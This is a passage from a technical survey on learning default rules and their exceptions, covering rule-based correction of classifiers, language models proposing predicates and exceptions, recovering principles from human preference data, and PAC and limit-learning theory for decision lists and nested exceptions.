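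Replacing the network with extracted rules can also lower overall accuracy, and would have lowered it by 8.5 percentage points on Trieu and Son's harder dataset. NN2Rules loses no accuracy, but people have to accept thousands of rules. With images, the rules replace only part of the network, so readers can check the rule about beds but not how the network recognizes a bed.

The benefit of training a network first is less clear for tables of named facts. FOLD-SE, which learns rules directly from the data, was on average as accurate as XGBoost. Training a network is easiest to justify when the facts have to be recognized in images or when features matter only in combination.

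### Using rules to correct a classifier

A compromise is to keep the classifier but replace some of its predictions with those of rules. In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, Wielinga and Heyninck (2025) trained a classifier and a set of FOLD-R++ rules on the same data. Their system uses the classifier's prediction if its confidence is above 0.6 and the rules' prediction otherwise. They tested it on five medical and biological datasets with four types of classifier. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent.

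| Dataset | Classifier | Classifier alone | Combined | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism screening | support vector machine | 72.6 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Protein location in *E. coli* | support vector machine | 57.1 | 87.5 | 95.2 |
| Heart disease | support vector machine | 63.5 | 71.3 | 74.3 |
| Kidney disease | support vector machine | 91.4 | 93.1 | 62.0 |
| Breast cancer | neural network | 93.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
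| Autism screening | random forest | 97.4 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Breast cancer | random forest | 96.4 | 95.5 | 94.4 |

The largest improvements came where the classifier was poor, and there the rules alone did about as well or better. Two of the random forests, which were already very accurate, became slightly worse because the rules overrode correct predictions. The kidney data best support combining rules with a classifier, because rules that were right only 62 percent of the time still improved an accurate classifier when applied only to its uncertain predictions.

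The system also uses the rules to explain its prediction when it follows the classifier, so the explanation can contradict the prediction. For one breast cancer patient, the neural network correctly predicted a malignant tumor with a confidence of nearly 1, while the rules pointed to a benign one. The system kept the network's prediction but gave an explanation that supported a benign diagnosis.

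People can also write the correcting rules themselves. Sen, Ray and Chakrabarti (2026), in *PHISHREV+*, did this for classifiers that detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. They studied the training data and wrote a default rule with three exceptions. If a classifier flags a page as phishing but the page contains descriptive metadata, the system treats it as legitimate, unless

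- its address is longer than 63 characters,
- the address lacks the prefix "www", or
- the site's domain name appears in the page title.

Four classifiers made 9,144 predictions about 2,286 test pages, and the rules changed five of those predictions. All five changes were correct, but they concerned only two pages, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The exceptions were deliberately conservative, which kept the system from clearing any real phishing page but also left almost all the false alarms in place.

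Sen and colleagues found that ordinary if-else code made the same five changes as the default rules. They argue that default rules are still worth using because each exception is explicit, every correction comes with a derivation, and adding a rule does not require retraining. Applying the rules to all the predictions took 0.3 seconds, while retraining the slowest classifier took 7.7 seconds, so the time saved would matter only for much larger models.

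## Having language models propose the rules and exceptions

FOLD and ILASP rely on people to supply predicates such as `emergency`. A language model has learned from ordinary text what usually excuses a broken promise, so it can suggest such predicates or write whole rules with their exceptions. Many of its suggestions are wrong, so supporters of this approach use the model only to make proposals, which a logic program or a person checks against the cases.

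### Supplying predicates and rules

In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2025) have language models write the language bias. One model proposes predicates from sample texts and a second criticizes them, for up to five rounds. A third then translates all the texts into facts, and a conventional solver looks for short rules that fit most of the labels.

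In one test, made-up descriptions of shoes were labeled by whether the shoes were suitable for business, and about a tenth of the training labels were wrong. The solver's rules were about 88 percent accurate with each of four language models, while a method in which the language model writes and refines the rules itself scored 95 to 98 percent. But on a harder task about arrangements of colored pieces, the solver's rules scored 77 to 81 percent and the other method scored 47 to 60 percent. The solver seems to help most when the rules concern relations between objects. Its rules can't contain `not`, so this system doesn't learn exceptions.

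In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to invent concepts that the data don't mention. The model defines a new predicate, Prolog runs the definition on some examples, and the model can revise it based on the results. The rule learner ALEPH then uses the new predicates. They tested this on nine kinds of poker hand, which they disguised as trains so that the models would not recognize them. Each card became a car, its suit a shape and its rank a load. When the cars had no fixed order, ALEPH could not learn any of the nine concepts by itself. With the new predicates, it found the correct rule in 80 percent of attempts, averaged over seven language models, compared with 58 percent without the Prolog check and 73 percent when the model criticized its own predicates. The language model also gives the new predicates meaningful names. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language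 Models* (2025) proposes adding such names afterwards to the output of conventional learners.

A language model can also write the entire theory. In *ALBI*, by Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), the model proposes three theories at a time, Prolog tests them, and the model receives a report of the mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 standard tasks, usually at the first attempt. Popper, a conventional learner, also solved all 30. It took 82 seconds per task on average, while ALBI took between 334 and 1,632 seconds.

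Benterki and colleagues then replaced the predicate names with meaningless ones. The models still solved every task, but the average number of rounds rose from 1.4–1.7 to 1.9–2.6, so meaningful names help but aren't essential. This is weaker evidence that the models reason from the examples alone, because they may remember public tasks even when the names are changed. Yu and colleagues, for example, found that a model immediately recognized poker when they used generic names instead of the train disguise.

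ALBI also shows that automatic checking can miss errors that the labeled examples don't expose. After finding a correct theory, ALBI prompts the model for a shorter one. On a task with no negative examples, GPT-5.4 Pro turned a correct rule into an incorrect one, which passed the Prolog check. Similarly, a model could delete the emergency exception from the promise rule, and the rule would still pass if no labeled case involved an emergency.

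### Writing the exception to a given default

Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, tests language models on exceptions specifically. Each of the 600 problems gives the model a default rule and several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, with two properties and two relations. There are seven default rules, all of the form

    for every x:  if condition(x) and not Ab(x), then conclusion(x)

The model must write a single formula α(x) to define `Ab(x)`, the predicate for abnormal objects. The formula is valid if the default holds in every world under this definition. The input does not label any objects as exceptions, but some must be exceptions because they break the default.

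For example, suppose the default is that people who make a promise keep it. Ann broke a promise in one world and Ben broke one in another, and both faced an emergency. "x faced an emergency" is then a valid definition of abnormality. So is "x made a promise", although it exempts everyone the rule applies to, so Batzoglou also counts exceptions. For each world, a solver finds the smallest number of objects that need exempting, and the model is scored on how many more its formula exempts. Even the best formula may exempt more than the minimum, because the model must use the same formula in every world, while the solver can choose objects separately for each.

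The problems treat missing facts in three ways:

- In ABD-Full, any fact not listed is false.
- In ABD-Partial, some facts about relations are unknown. The formula is valid if at least one way of filling them in makes the default hold, and the cost is for the most favorable way.
- In ABD-Skeptical, the default must hold however one fills in the unknown facts, and the cost is for the least favorable way.

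The next table combines all three and gives the share of problems with a valid formula, the average number of unnecessary exceptions per world among valid formulas, and the average formula size in symbols. Each problem also had five worlds that the model never saw.

| Model | Valid, given worlds | Extra exceptions | Size | Valid, fresh worlds | Extra exceptions, fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
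| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 1.05 | 15 | 62% | 2.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 1.30 | 12 | 70% | 2.37 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 1.55 | 11 | 81% | 2.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 1.51 | 11 | 82% | 2.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 1.25 | 22 | 62% | 2.45 |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 1.21 | 17 | 59% | 2.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 0.42 | 66 | 25% | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 1.23 | 17 | 50% | 2.13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 72% | 1.84 | 11 | 65% | 2.85 |
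| GPT-4o | 20% | 3.04 | 7 | 19% | 4.01 |
| Hermes 4 | 2% | 2.80 | 7 | 3% | 4.71 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the lower bound, but with long formulas that fit the particular worlds it had seen. It often needed fewer exceptions than the rule used to generate the problem, but only a quarter of its formulas worked in the fresh worlds. Across models, formulas no longer than the generating rule remained valid 85 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for longer ones. This supports the preference for short theories built into ILASP's search.

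The formulas' problems in the fresh worlds depended on how missing facts were treated. In ABD-Full and ABD-Partial, formulas that remained valid typically exempted about one more unnecessary object per world than before. In ABD-Skeptical, formulas that remained valid exempted few additional unnecessary objects, but many formulas became invalid. The share of Claude Opus 4.6's formulas that were valid there fell from 99 to 49 percent.

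Batzoglou queried the models between January and March 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Each model had only one attempt at each problem, so the results measure the quality of first proposals. A model might do better if it received feedback from the solver.

### How far an exception should reach

In *DeFAb*, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) built a similar test from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. The October 2026 version has 336 held-out tasks. The model must supply a missing fact in 150 of them, a missing rule in another 150, and an exception in the remaining 36. An exception passes if it withdraws one challenged prediction and leaves all the others in place.

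Two of the six model deployments, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all 336 tasks with both prompt styles. The other four were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and their results are weak evidence of how well they reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved every task with one prompt style but only 133 with the other, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 273 with one and 38 with the other. Of the 1,054 failures, 652 were answers that broke the required format or rules, and 366 ran into the length limit. Only 36 were answers that followed the format and rules but failed to solve the problem. Even stronger models have appeared since, but this test could not show whether they are better than the two that solved every task.

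A simple symbolic repair also solves all 336 tasks, so they do not require a language model. The repair can pass the exception tasks by naming only the individual observed. For instance, if a penguin contradicts the rule that birds fly, the exception "this penguin" removes the one wrong prediction and changes nothing else. Taken literally, the condition that other predictions stay unchanged even rules out the sensible exception, "penguins", whenever the theory contains a second penguin, because that exception would also remove the prediction that the second penguin flies.

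Cooper and colleagues propose a new test that fixes the intended reach of the exception. Each task would include further individuals to whom the exception should apply (the transfer set) and others to whom it should not. The model would see these individuals but not which group each belongs to. An answer would pass only if

    withdrawn predictions = challenged prediction + transfer set

Here is how three exceptions would fare if the theory contains the observed penguin, a second penguin and two other birds.

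| Exception | Predictions of flight withdrawn | Released test | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| This penguin | the observed penguin | pass | fail |
| Penguins | both penguins | fail | pass |
| Birds | all four birds | fail | fail |

In the planned tasks, how far a rule is meant to apply is determined from biologists' records of which groups of species a gene function can occur in. Such records don't exist for most moral rules, so people would have to judge more cases or state their reasons.

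The new dataset is unfinished. Cooper and colleagues plan to use it to study whether models learn more from correct exceptions than from rejected ones, and whether feedback about an exception's consequences helps them revise that exception. They require that a symbolic search solve every task, so the dataset will test whether language models can learn to choose the right scope, but not whether they can do so where symbolic methods fail.

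### From pairwise choices to principles

Companies that develop language models often ask people which of two responses is better, but usually don't record their reasons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to recover a short list of principles, or "constitution", that explains these judgments.

1. A language model looks at one pair of responses and the person's choice, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for the other pairs.
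2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The method keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. For every pair, a language model decides which response each principle favors, or that the principle is irrelevant.
5. The method discards principles that are unhelpful or rarely relevant, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions, and keeps the top few.

A language model reads the list and predicts people's choices, which measures how well the list explains the data. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general preferences, GPT-4o did about as well without the list, presumably because it already shared most of those preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the choices. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed choices on its own and with 66 percent after reading principles learned from 65 of them. The list therefore carried information about the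 choices but left about a third of them unexplained.

Later methods derive the principles differently. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) groups response pairs by how the two responses differ, since a single pair is a poor basis for a general principle. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) checks candidate criteria before compressing them into a small set. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) instead use a neural network to find recurring features. They found that users of the site LMArena tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Their method can also learn how much weight each person gives to a feature.

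A more basic problem is that a choice can have several explanations. In one example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer response, and explained in writing that the other sounded snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, one might have inferred a preference for detail. Bell and colleagues therefore extract principles from these written explanations, much as the reason model of precedent uses the court's stated reason as well as its verdict.

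Of 51 people surveyed, 40 preferred the new list to one from Inverse Constitutional AI for governing AI in the United States. This doesn't show that the explanations caused this preference. Half of the new list came from a separate survey about how AI should behave, and many participants said they liked the list's emphasis on safety, ethics or fairness, themes that were much more common in that survey than in the explanations. When other participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either list.

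### A list without priorities

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, object that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. If one principle favors accuracy and another brevity, nothing in the list determines which prevails. A language model that applies the list settles such conflicts in ways that readers can't learn from the list.

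They compared this with more transparent ways of combining the same principles, on three datasets with six language models. They also tested a refined method, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and has the model rewrite mediocre ones based on where they succeed and fail. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each combination predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50.

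| How the principles combine | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| A language model decides | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| Many decision trees together | 61.3 | 64.6 |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same answer 73 percent of the time. ICAI+ raised this to 78 percent. The principles' wording can also be interpreted in different ways. When two language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 72 percent of the time on which response it favored, compared with about 80 percent when the same model answered twice.

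The method in the third row of the table does use a priority order, but it ranks principles by overall accuracy, which can give the wrong result when two principles conflict. Suppose people judge 1,000 cases involving a promise, 40 of which also involve an emergency. They choose to help in 38 of the emergencies and to keep the promise in the other 962 cases.

| Principle | Relevant cases | Correct | Accuracy | Correct minus incorrect |
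|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep promises | 1,000 | 962 | 96.2% | 924 |
| Help in an emergency | 40 | 38 | 95.0% | 36 |

"Keep promises" ranks first on both measures, although it loses 38 of the 40 conflicts. At its default setting, Inverse Constitutional AI would discard the emergency principle, because it drops any principle relevant to less than a tenth of the data. A principle's wording could include an exception, and the rewriting step in ICAI+ might add one, but neither method specifically looks for exceptions.

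A decision tree could learn from these votes that emergencies take priority over promises. On the real data, however, the trees did no better than a simple majority vote. Clifford and colleagues suggest this is because small trees express priorities well but are poor at adding up many weak considerations. A strict order of 29 principles needs a tree with only 59 endpoints, while an exact majority vote needs at least 16,384. If people choose between responses by adding up many weak considerations, a short list of priorities will not reproduce their choices well, however carefully a language model words the principles.

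## How many examples and how much computing are needed

Learning a theory takes people's time to judge cases and a computer's time to search for rules that fit the verdicts. The two amounts of time can be very different. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data, gives estimates of both that don't depend on a particular dataset.

### Probably approximately correct learning

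In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a standard now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives random cases with their correct verdicts and must return an approximately correct theory, meaning one that is wrong about at most a share ε of new cases. Because a random sample can be unrepresentative, the standard allows the learner to fail with probability at most δ.

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) gives a short proof of how many cases are enough. Suppose the learner returns any theory from a finite set H that fits all m of its cases.

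1. A theory that is wrong about more than a share ε of cases fits one random case with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m cases with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. There are at most |H| such bad theories, so the probability that any of them fits all the cases is at most |H| × (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Since (1 − ε)ᵐ is at most e^(−εm), this probability is no greater than δ if

       m ≥ (1/ε) × [ ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ]

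For example, suppose people have named ten reasons and the side each one favors, and the highest-ranked reason present in a case decides it. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible rankings, and ln 10! is about 15.1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 10 × (15.1 + 3.0), or just over 181. A learner that sees 182 cases therefore has a 95 percent chance of finding a ranking that gives the right answer in at least 90 percent of new cases.

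The proof assumes that the cases are independent random draws, that new cases come from the same source, and that some theory in H gives all the correct verdicts. Court decisions probably violate the first two assumptions, since people often settle disputes when the outcome is clear. As with fidelity, a theory can have a low error rate and still lack an exception. If 4 percent of promises involve an emergency, the learner needs an ε below 0.04 to rule out "keep every promise". At ε = 0.02, it would need 906 cases.

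Choosing which cases to ask about helps far more than adding random ones. Rivest points out that a yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit of information, so identifying one of 3.6 million rankings takes at least about 22 verdicts. If people can compare any two reasons directly, a good sorting method needs only 22 comparisons to find the exact ranking. This favors asking people about selected conflicts, as long as they can judge such simple cases reliably.

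The formula also shows that a permissive language bias requires few extra examples. Adding a rule to ILASP's list of permitted rules doubles the number of possible theories, but at ε = 0.1 this requires only about seven more examples. The video task had 3,370 permitted rules. The formula requires about 23,400 examples if any combination of them could be the right theory, but only about 390 if a theory of at most five rules is enough. ILASP's preference for short theories therefore has a statistical justification, and it also makes the theories easier to read.

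These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and learners often need fewer examples in practice. For the 267,000 theories in Law's journey benchmark, the formula gives 155 orderings, but in a similar experiment ILASP averaged about 93 percent accuracy with 40 orderings.

### Decision lists

Rivest's main result concerns decision lists, which are sequences of if-else rules. The first rule whose condition holds gives the verdict, and the last rule applies to every remaining case. Exceptions come first and general patterns later, as in this list for the four promise cases:

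    if emergency:      do not keep
    else if promise:   keep
    else:              do not keep

Rivest's algorithm searches for a condition that covers only cases with the same verdict. It makes this condition the next rule, removes the cases it covers, and repeats. If it tries `promise`, `rain` and `emergency` in that order, the first two fail because each covers cases with both verdicts. `emergency` covers only c3, so it becomes the first rule. Among the remaining cases, `promise` covers only c1 and c2, which have the same verdict, so it becomes the second rule. The last rule covers c4.

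Like FOLD, Rivest's algorithm searches greedily, but it finds a list that fits the data whenever one exists, because a list that fits all the cases also fits those that remain after some are removed. FOLD can miss a theory that fits. If each rule may have at most a fixed number k of conditions, the running time of Rivest's algorithm is polynomial in the number of facts and cases. With k = 2, it also solves the problem of driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France, which FOLD could not solve.

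The next table shows the results of the PAC formula for several kinds of theory, again with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The count of decision lists includes every order of the possible conditions, with each condition either left out or attached to one of the two verdicts.

| Theories the learner may choose | Cases needed, 10 facts | Cases needed, 30 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings of reasons whose sides people have fixed | 182 | 777 |
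| Decision lists with one condition per rule | 680 | 2,583 |
| Decision lists with up to two conditions per rule | about 10,900 | about 137,000 |
| Any assignment of verdicts to cases | 7,128 | about 7.4 billion |

For ten facts, the third figure is higher than the fourth because many different lists produce the same verdicts, so the fourth figure applies. For 30 facts, restricting the form of the rules makes a very large difference.

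The first two rows support having people name the reasons and leaving only the ranking to the program. With ten facts, this cuts the number of cases by almost three quarters. But if people assign a reason to the wrong side, there may be no ranking that fits, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Decision lists with at most k conditions per rule can express every theory that a set of rules with the same limit can express when all its rules support one verdict, whichever verdict that is. They can also express some theories that no such set can. One step in Rivest's proof of this result was wrong, but Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, proved a stronger theorem from which the result follows.

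Finding the shortest list of rules that fits the examples is NP-hard. Rivest describes a related problem in which allowing a wider range of theories makes learning easier. Finding a theory with at most two rules for one verdict is NP-hard in general if the rules can be of any length, but a program can efficiently learn an equivalent theory in a more flexible form. Limiting the number of rules may make a theory easier to read and reduce the data needed to learn it, but it can also make the search much harder.

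### Several levels of exceptions

A decision list can represent nested exceptions, but it doesn't group them into levels. *Learning Hierarchical Rule Sets* (Kivinen, Mannila and Ukkonen, 1992) allows any number of rules on each of k levels. All the rules on a level give the same verdict, and higher levels override lower ones. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time and fits every training case. If the smallest rule set that fits the m cases has size n, the algorithm returns one whose size is at most on the order of (n log m)ᵏ.

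*An Algorithm for Learning Hierarchical Classifiers*, by Kivinen, Mannila and colleagues, describes a greedy algorithm that starts with a default verdict and collects the cases that contradict it. Each possible exception rule has a weight, which includes the weight of the rule's own exceptions. The algorithm repeatedly chooses the rule with the lowest weight per contradictory case it covers. The total weight of the chosen rules can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, and the excess builds up with each level of exceptions.

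This guarantee requires a great deal of data for deep theories. With n = 10 and 1,000 cases, log m is about 7. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on the theory's size is then 70 for one level of exceptions and 4,900 for two. A theory of size 4,900 could list the cases, so the guarantee is informative here for a default rule with exceptions, but not when those exceptions have their own exceptions.

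The algorithm can do much better in practice. Kivinen and colleagues used it to learn Finnish hyphenation from 14,880 possible hyphen positions. By default, the learned theory forbids a hyphen. One level of patterns allows hyphens, and a higher level forbids some of them. Its 100 short patterns fit every example. An earlier method had produced automata with about 100 states and 250 transitions, which were too large to understand easily. The researchers don't report testing the new theory on other words.

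Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, represent exceptions by subtracting one set of cases from another. "Keep promises except in emergencies, unless others are already helping" becomes

    promise − (emergency − help)

The Total Recall algorithm finds the smallest permitted set that contains all the positive cases. If this set also contains negative cases, the algorithm finds the smallest permitted set that contains those, subtracts it, and repeats the process for any positive cases it removed by mistake. The permitted sets must be intersection-closed, which roughly means that the overlap of permitted sets is also a permitted set, so that a smallest set always exists.

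Suppose each permitted set consists of all the cases in which certain facts are present. In the four promise cases, the smallest permitted set containing c1 and c2 is the set of cases with `promise`. That set also contains c3, and the smallest permitted set containing c3 is the set of cases with a promise, rain and an emergency. Total Recall therefore learns the same narrow exception as AA-CBR.

Helmbold and colleagues prove that Total Recall needs an optimal or nearly optimal number of random examples, and Auer (2000) gives a version that tolerates some wrong labels. A condition in a nested difference can combine any number of facts, unlike one in Rivest's lists, but each level contains only one set. If the sets can't refer to absent facts, a nested difference can't express a promise rule with two unrelated exceptions, such as an emergency and a release from the promise. In the rules Kivinen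 and colleagues study, one level can contain both exceptions.

These results show that a program can efficiently learn defaults with nested exceptions, which is the hope behind FOLD and ABA Learning. They don't guarantee that FOLD itself will do well on new cases, because it may fit its training data merely by listing individual cases by name.

### When case descriptions leave out facts

If every case description is complete, "keep promises except in emergencies" is an ordinary function that assigns one verdict to each description. Reasoning becomes nonmonotonic only when some facts are unknown. *Learning Default Concepts* (Schuurmans and Greiner, 1994) models the missing facts with a "blocker", a random process that hides some of a case's facts from the classifier. The classifier's best guess may then change when a hidden fact, such as an emergency, is revealed. *Learning to Classify Incomplete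 Examples* (Schuurmans and Greiner, 1997) shows that classifying incomplete cases requires default functions that behave this way.

They extend PAC learning to such defaults. The blocker, which hides facts, is part of the random process that generates the cases, so the learned defaults suit only new cases whose facts are hidden in the same way. For example, suppose promises should be kept except in an emergency, and 40 out of 1,000 promises involve one. If the blocker hides this fact at random, "keep" is the best guess when it is missing, and is right about 96 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the records rule out an emergency in 940 of the 960 ordinary cases but leave the entry blank in the other 20 and in all 40 emergencies. Two thirds of the blank entries are then emergencies, so the best guess for a blank is "do not keep". This default is accurate, but it reflects how people filled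 in the records as well as what they think about promises.

Missing facts can also make learning easier. *Handling Missing Information*, a research summary on Russell Greiner's website, describes his work with Adam Grove and Alexander Kogan on blockers that hide only irrelevant facts. If the visible facts in each case are enough to determine the verdict, each case directly gives a correct rule. For instance, "emergency: do not keep" leaves out the rain because it didn't matter. Learning decision trees and sets of rules of any length seems hard under the ordinary PAC standard but becomes trivial with such a blocker. The reason model of precedent has a similar advantage, because a court's stated reason leaves out facts the court did not need for its decision.

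A learner that sees too few of the facts in each case may fail no matter how much data or computing it has. *On Restricted-Focus-of-Attention Learnability of Boolean Functions*, by Birkendorf, Dichterman and colleagues, studies learners that can see only some of the facts in each case but can choose which ones. To learn decision lists with one condition per rule, such a learner must see at least half of the facts in every case, which would be at least 13 of CATO's 26 factors. This result assumes that the learner must succeed however the facts are distributed. If it knows how often each combination of facts occurs, seeing one fact per case is enough in principle.

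### Answering questions without writing down a theory

A learned rule is usually only approximately true, so it may not be safe to use in a logical argument. In Valiant's PAC semantics, a formula is (1 − ε)-valid if it holds in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) shows that the error of a conclusion is at most the sum of the errors of its premises. A conclusion that follows from five rules, each true in 98 percent of cases, is therefore true in at least 90 percent. In the worst case the error equals this sum, so long chains of learned rules require each rule to be very accurate.

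Juba also avoids finding the rules. His work builds on "learning to reason", a framework in which Roni Khardon and Dan Roth showed that combining a hard learning problem with a hard reasoning problem can make the whole task tractable. They deliberately avoided theorem proving, but Juba uses proofs so that people can supply background knowledge.

In his example, we know that the birds in an aviary fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time, we see that most of the birds don't eat fish. We can conclude that most of them fly, although we haven't seen any of them fly and our background knowledge doesn't tell us how many are penguins. The method works roughly as follows:

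1. It takes an incomplete example, such as one bird, and inserts the visible facts into the background knowledge and the question.
2. It searches for a short proof of the answer. For a bird that doesn't eat fish, it can prove that the bird isn't a penguin and therefore flies.
3. It repeats this for the other examples and accepts the answer if it finds a proof in a large enough share of them.

Which facts are missing can depend on the case itself, as in Loizos Michael's model of "masking", but the visible facts must often be enough to establish any premise the proof takes from the examples. The method is efficient only for restricted kinds of proof, because finding proofs in general is too hard.

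*Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (Juba, 2018) extends the approach to questions about probabilities and averages. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2023) extends it to agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs. These results show that a program can answer questions about incomplete cases efficiently. But because the program learns implicitly, it doesn't produce a written theory whose exceptions and priorities people could read or correct.

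### Learning in the limit

PAC learning requires a good theory after a limited number of cases. An earlier standard, identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold proposed in 1967, sets no bound on that number. The learner sees an endless sequence of cases and proposes a theory after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always proposes the same correct theory. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

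If the cases have correct labels, a simple method works for many kinds of default theory. The learner lists all the possible theories in some order and always proposes the first one that fits every case so far. A wrong theory disagrees with the correct one about some case, and once that case appears, the learner rejects the wrong theory permanently. Only finitely many theories come before the first correct one, so the learner eventually reaches it and stays there.

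This argument has three requirements:

- The correct theory is on the list.
- Every possible case eventually appears, with a complete description and the right verdict.
- The learner can always work out what a theory implies about a case.

Stratified programs with a finite number of objects meet the last requirement. Reiter's default logic with unrestricted first-order formulas does not, because no algorithm can always determine whether a justification is consistent. Even when the method works, the learner may have to reject an enormous number of theories first, so the result shows only that learning is possible in principle.

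Gold also proved that positive cases alone are often not enough. Suppose cases differ only in how many people are waiting for you, and the learner sees only cases in which you should keep the appointment. The correct theory might be "always keep it" or "keep it only if the number waiting is on this list", for any finite list. A learner that can identify every finite list will fail on the first theory. We can show it the number 1 until it proposes the list {1}, then add 2 until it proposes {1, 2}, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the correct theory is "always keep it", but the learner keeps changing its answer forever.

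The same argument applies to any set of theories that includes every finite list and at least one infinite list. It doesn't apply when there is a fixed number of yes-or-no facts, because these allow only finitely many theories, so the learner can always propose the narrowest theory that fits. But if every combination of verdicts is possible, the narrowest theory approves only the combinations of facts that the learner has already seen.

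Records that show only acceptable behavior are therefore a poor source of exceptions, because "always keep your promise" fits all of them. In Helmbold and colleagues' work, a learner can find a single intersection-closed set from positive cases alone, but the algorithms for nested differences also use negative cases.

### The cost of finding priorities

Priorities can be hard to find even when people have already written the rules. *Learning Possibilistic Logic Theories from Default Rules* (Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert, 2016) studies this problem. People label default rules, such as "birds typically fly", as valid or invalid, instead of judging individual cases. The learner must then sort a set of formulas into levels of certainty. To answer a question, the theory's user adds the known facts and discards levels, starting with the least certain, until the rest is consistent.

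For instance, a theory might place "it flies" on a low level and "penguins do not fly" on a higher one. If we know only that something is a bird, both formulas are consistent with this, so we conclude that it flies. If we know that it is a penguin, the two formulas conflict, and we discard the lower one.

Kuželka and colleagues use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to measure how much data this requires. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the available theories can label in every possible way. The larger it is, the more examples a learner needs to rule out theories that fit only by chance. For n fixed formulas on at most k levels, it is at most n × log2 k. Ten formulas on ten levels have a VC dimension of at most 33, so the amount of data is manageable. The bound assumes that people have already chosen the formulas and that the labeled rules are an independent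 random sample.

The computing is much harder. Deciding whether any ranking of the formulas fits all the labels is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which presumably makes it harder than any problem in NP. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice, here a ranking, works for every possible response. Even checking a proposed ranking requires solving logical satisfiability problems. Kuželka and colleagues therefore use an approximate method, which can handle thousands of default rules.

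Law, Russo and Broda proved in 2018 that deciding whether an ILASP task has a solution is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the programs contain no variables. Guido Governatori and others proved in 2014 that revising a defeasible logic theory by changing only its priorities is NP-complete. This problem is presumably easier because a program can quickly work out what follows from a proposed ranking, although it may still have to try many rankings.

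Rivest's algorithm quickly finds a suitable ranking if each reason directly supports a verdict and the highest-ranked reason present decides the case. Learning priorities becomes hard when conclusions depend on how several rules interact.

The reason model of precedent takes little computing to apply but can need an enormous number of cases. With CATO's 26 factors, there is a set of 10,400,600 case descriptions in which, under the result model, no verdict on one settles any of the others. The VC dimension is therefore at least that large. A single ranking of the 26 factors would need only 643 cases by the PAC formula, but it could not express the judgment that two weaker factors together outweigh a stronger one.

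When there are few judgments and a simple ranking is adequate, these results favor having people name the reasons and choose which conflicts to judge. If the theory needs interacting rules, ILASP's exact search makes good use of scarce examples but may take too long. For large tables of complete cases, greedy methods are more practical, and some, such as Rivest's algorithm, come with a guarantee.

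## When labels conflict: exception, error or disagreement

Suppose a learner has found the rule "keep your promises" and then receives a case in which someone made a promise and the verdict was not to keep it. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The case is a real exception, such as an emergency.
- Someone recorded the wrong verdict.
- The description leaves out a fact that mattered, for example that the friend had released the person from the promise.
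- The judge ranks values differently from the people who judged the other cases.

Depending on why the labels conflict, the repair may be to add an exception, correct a label, add a predicate, or record who gave each label. *Know your exceptions* (2024), a comparison of nonmonotonic logics, describes an exception as a case that lacks the general property without making the default rule false. This doesn't specify what justifies excluding a case, so a learner needs its own criterion. Without one, it could treat every counterexample as an exception.

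### Exceptions that shorten the description

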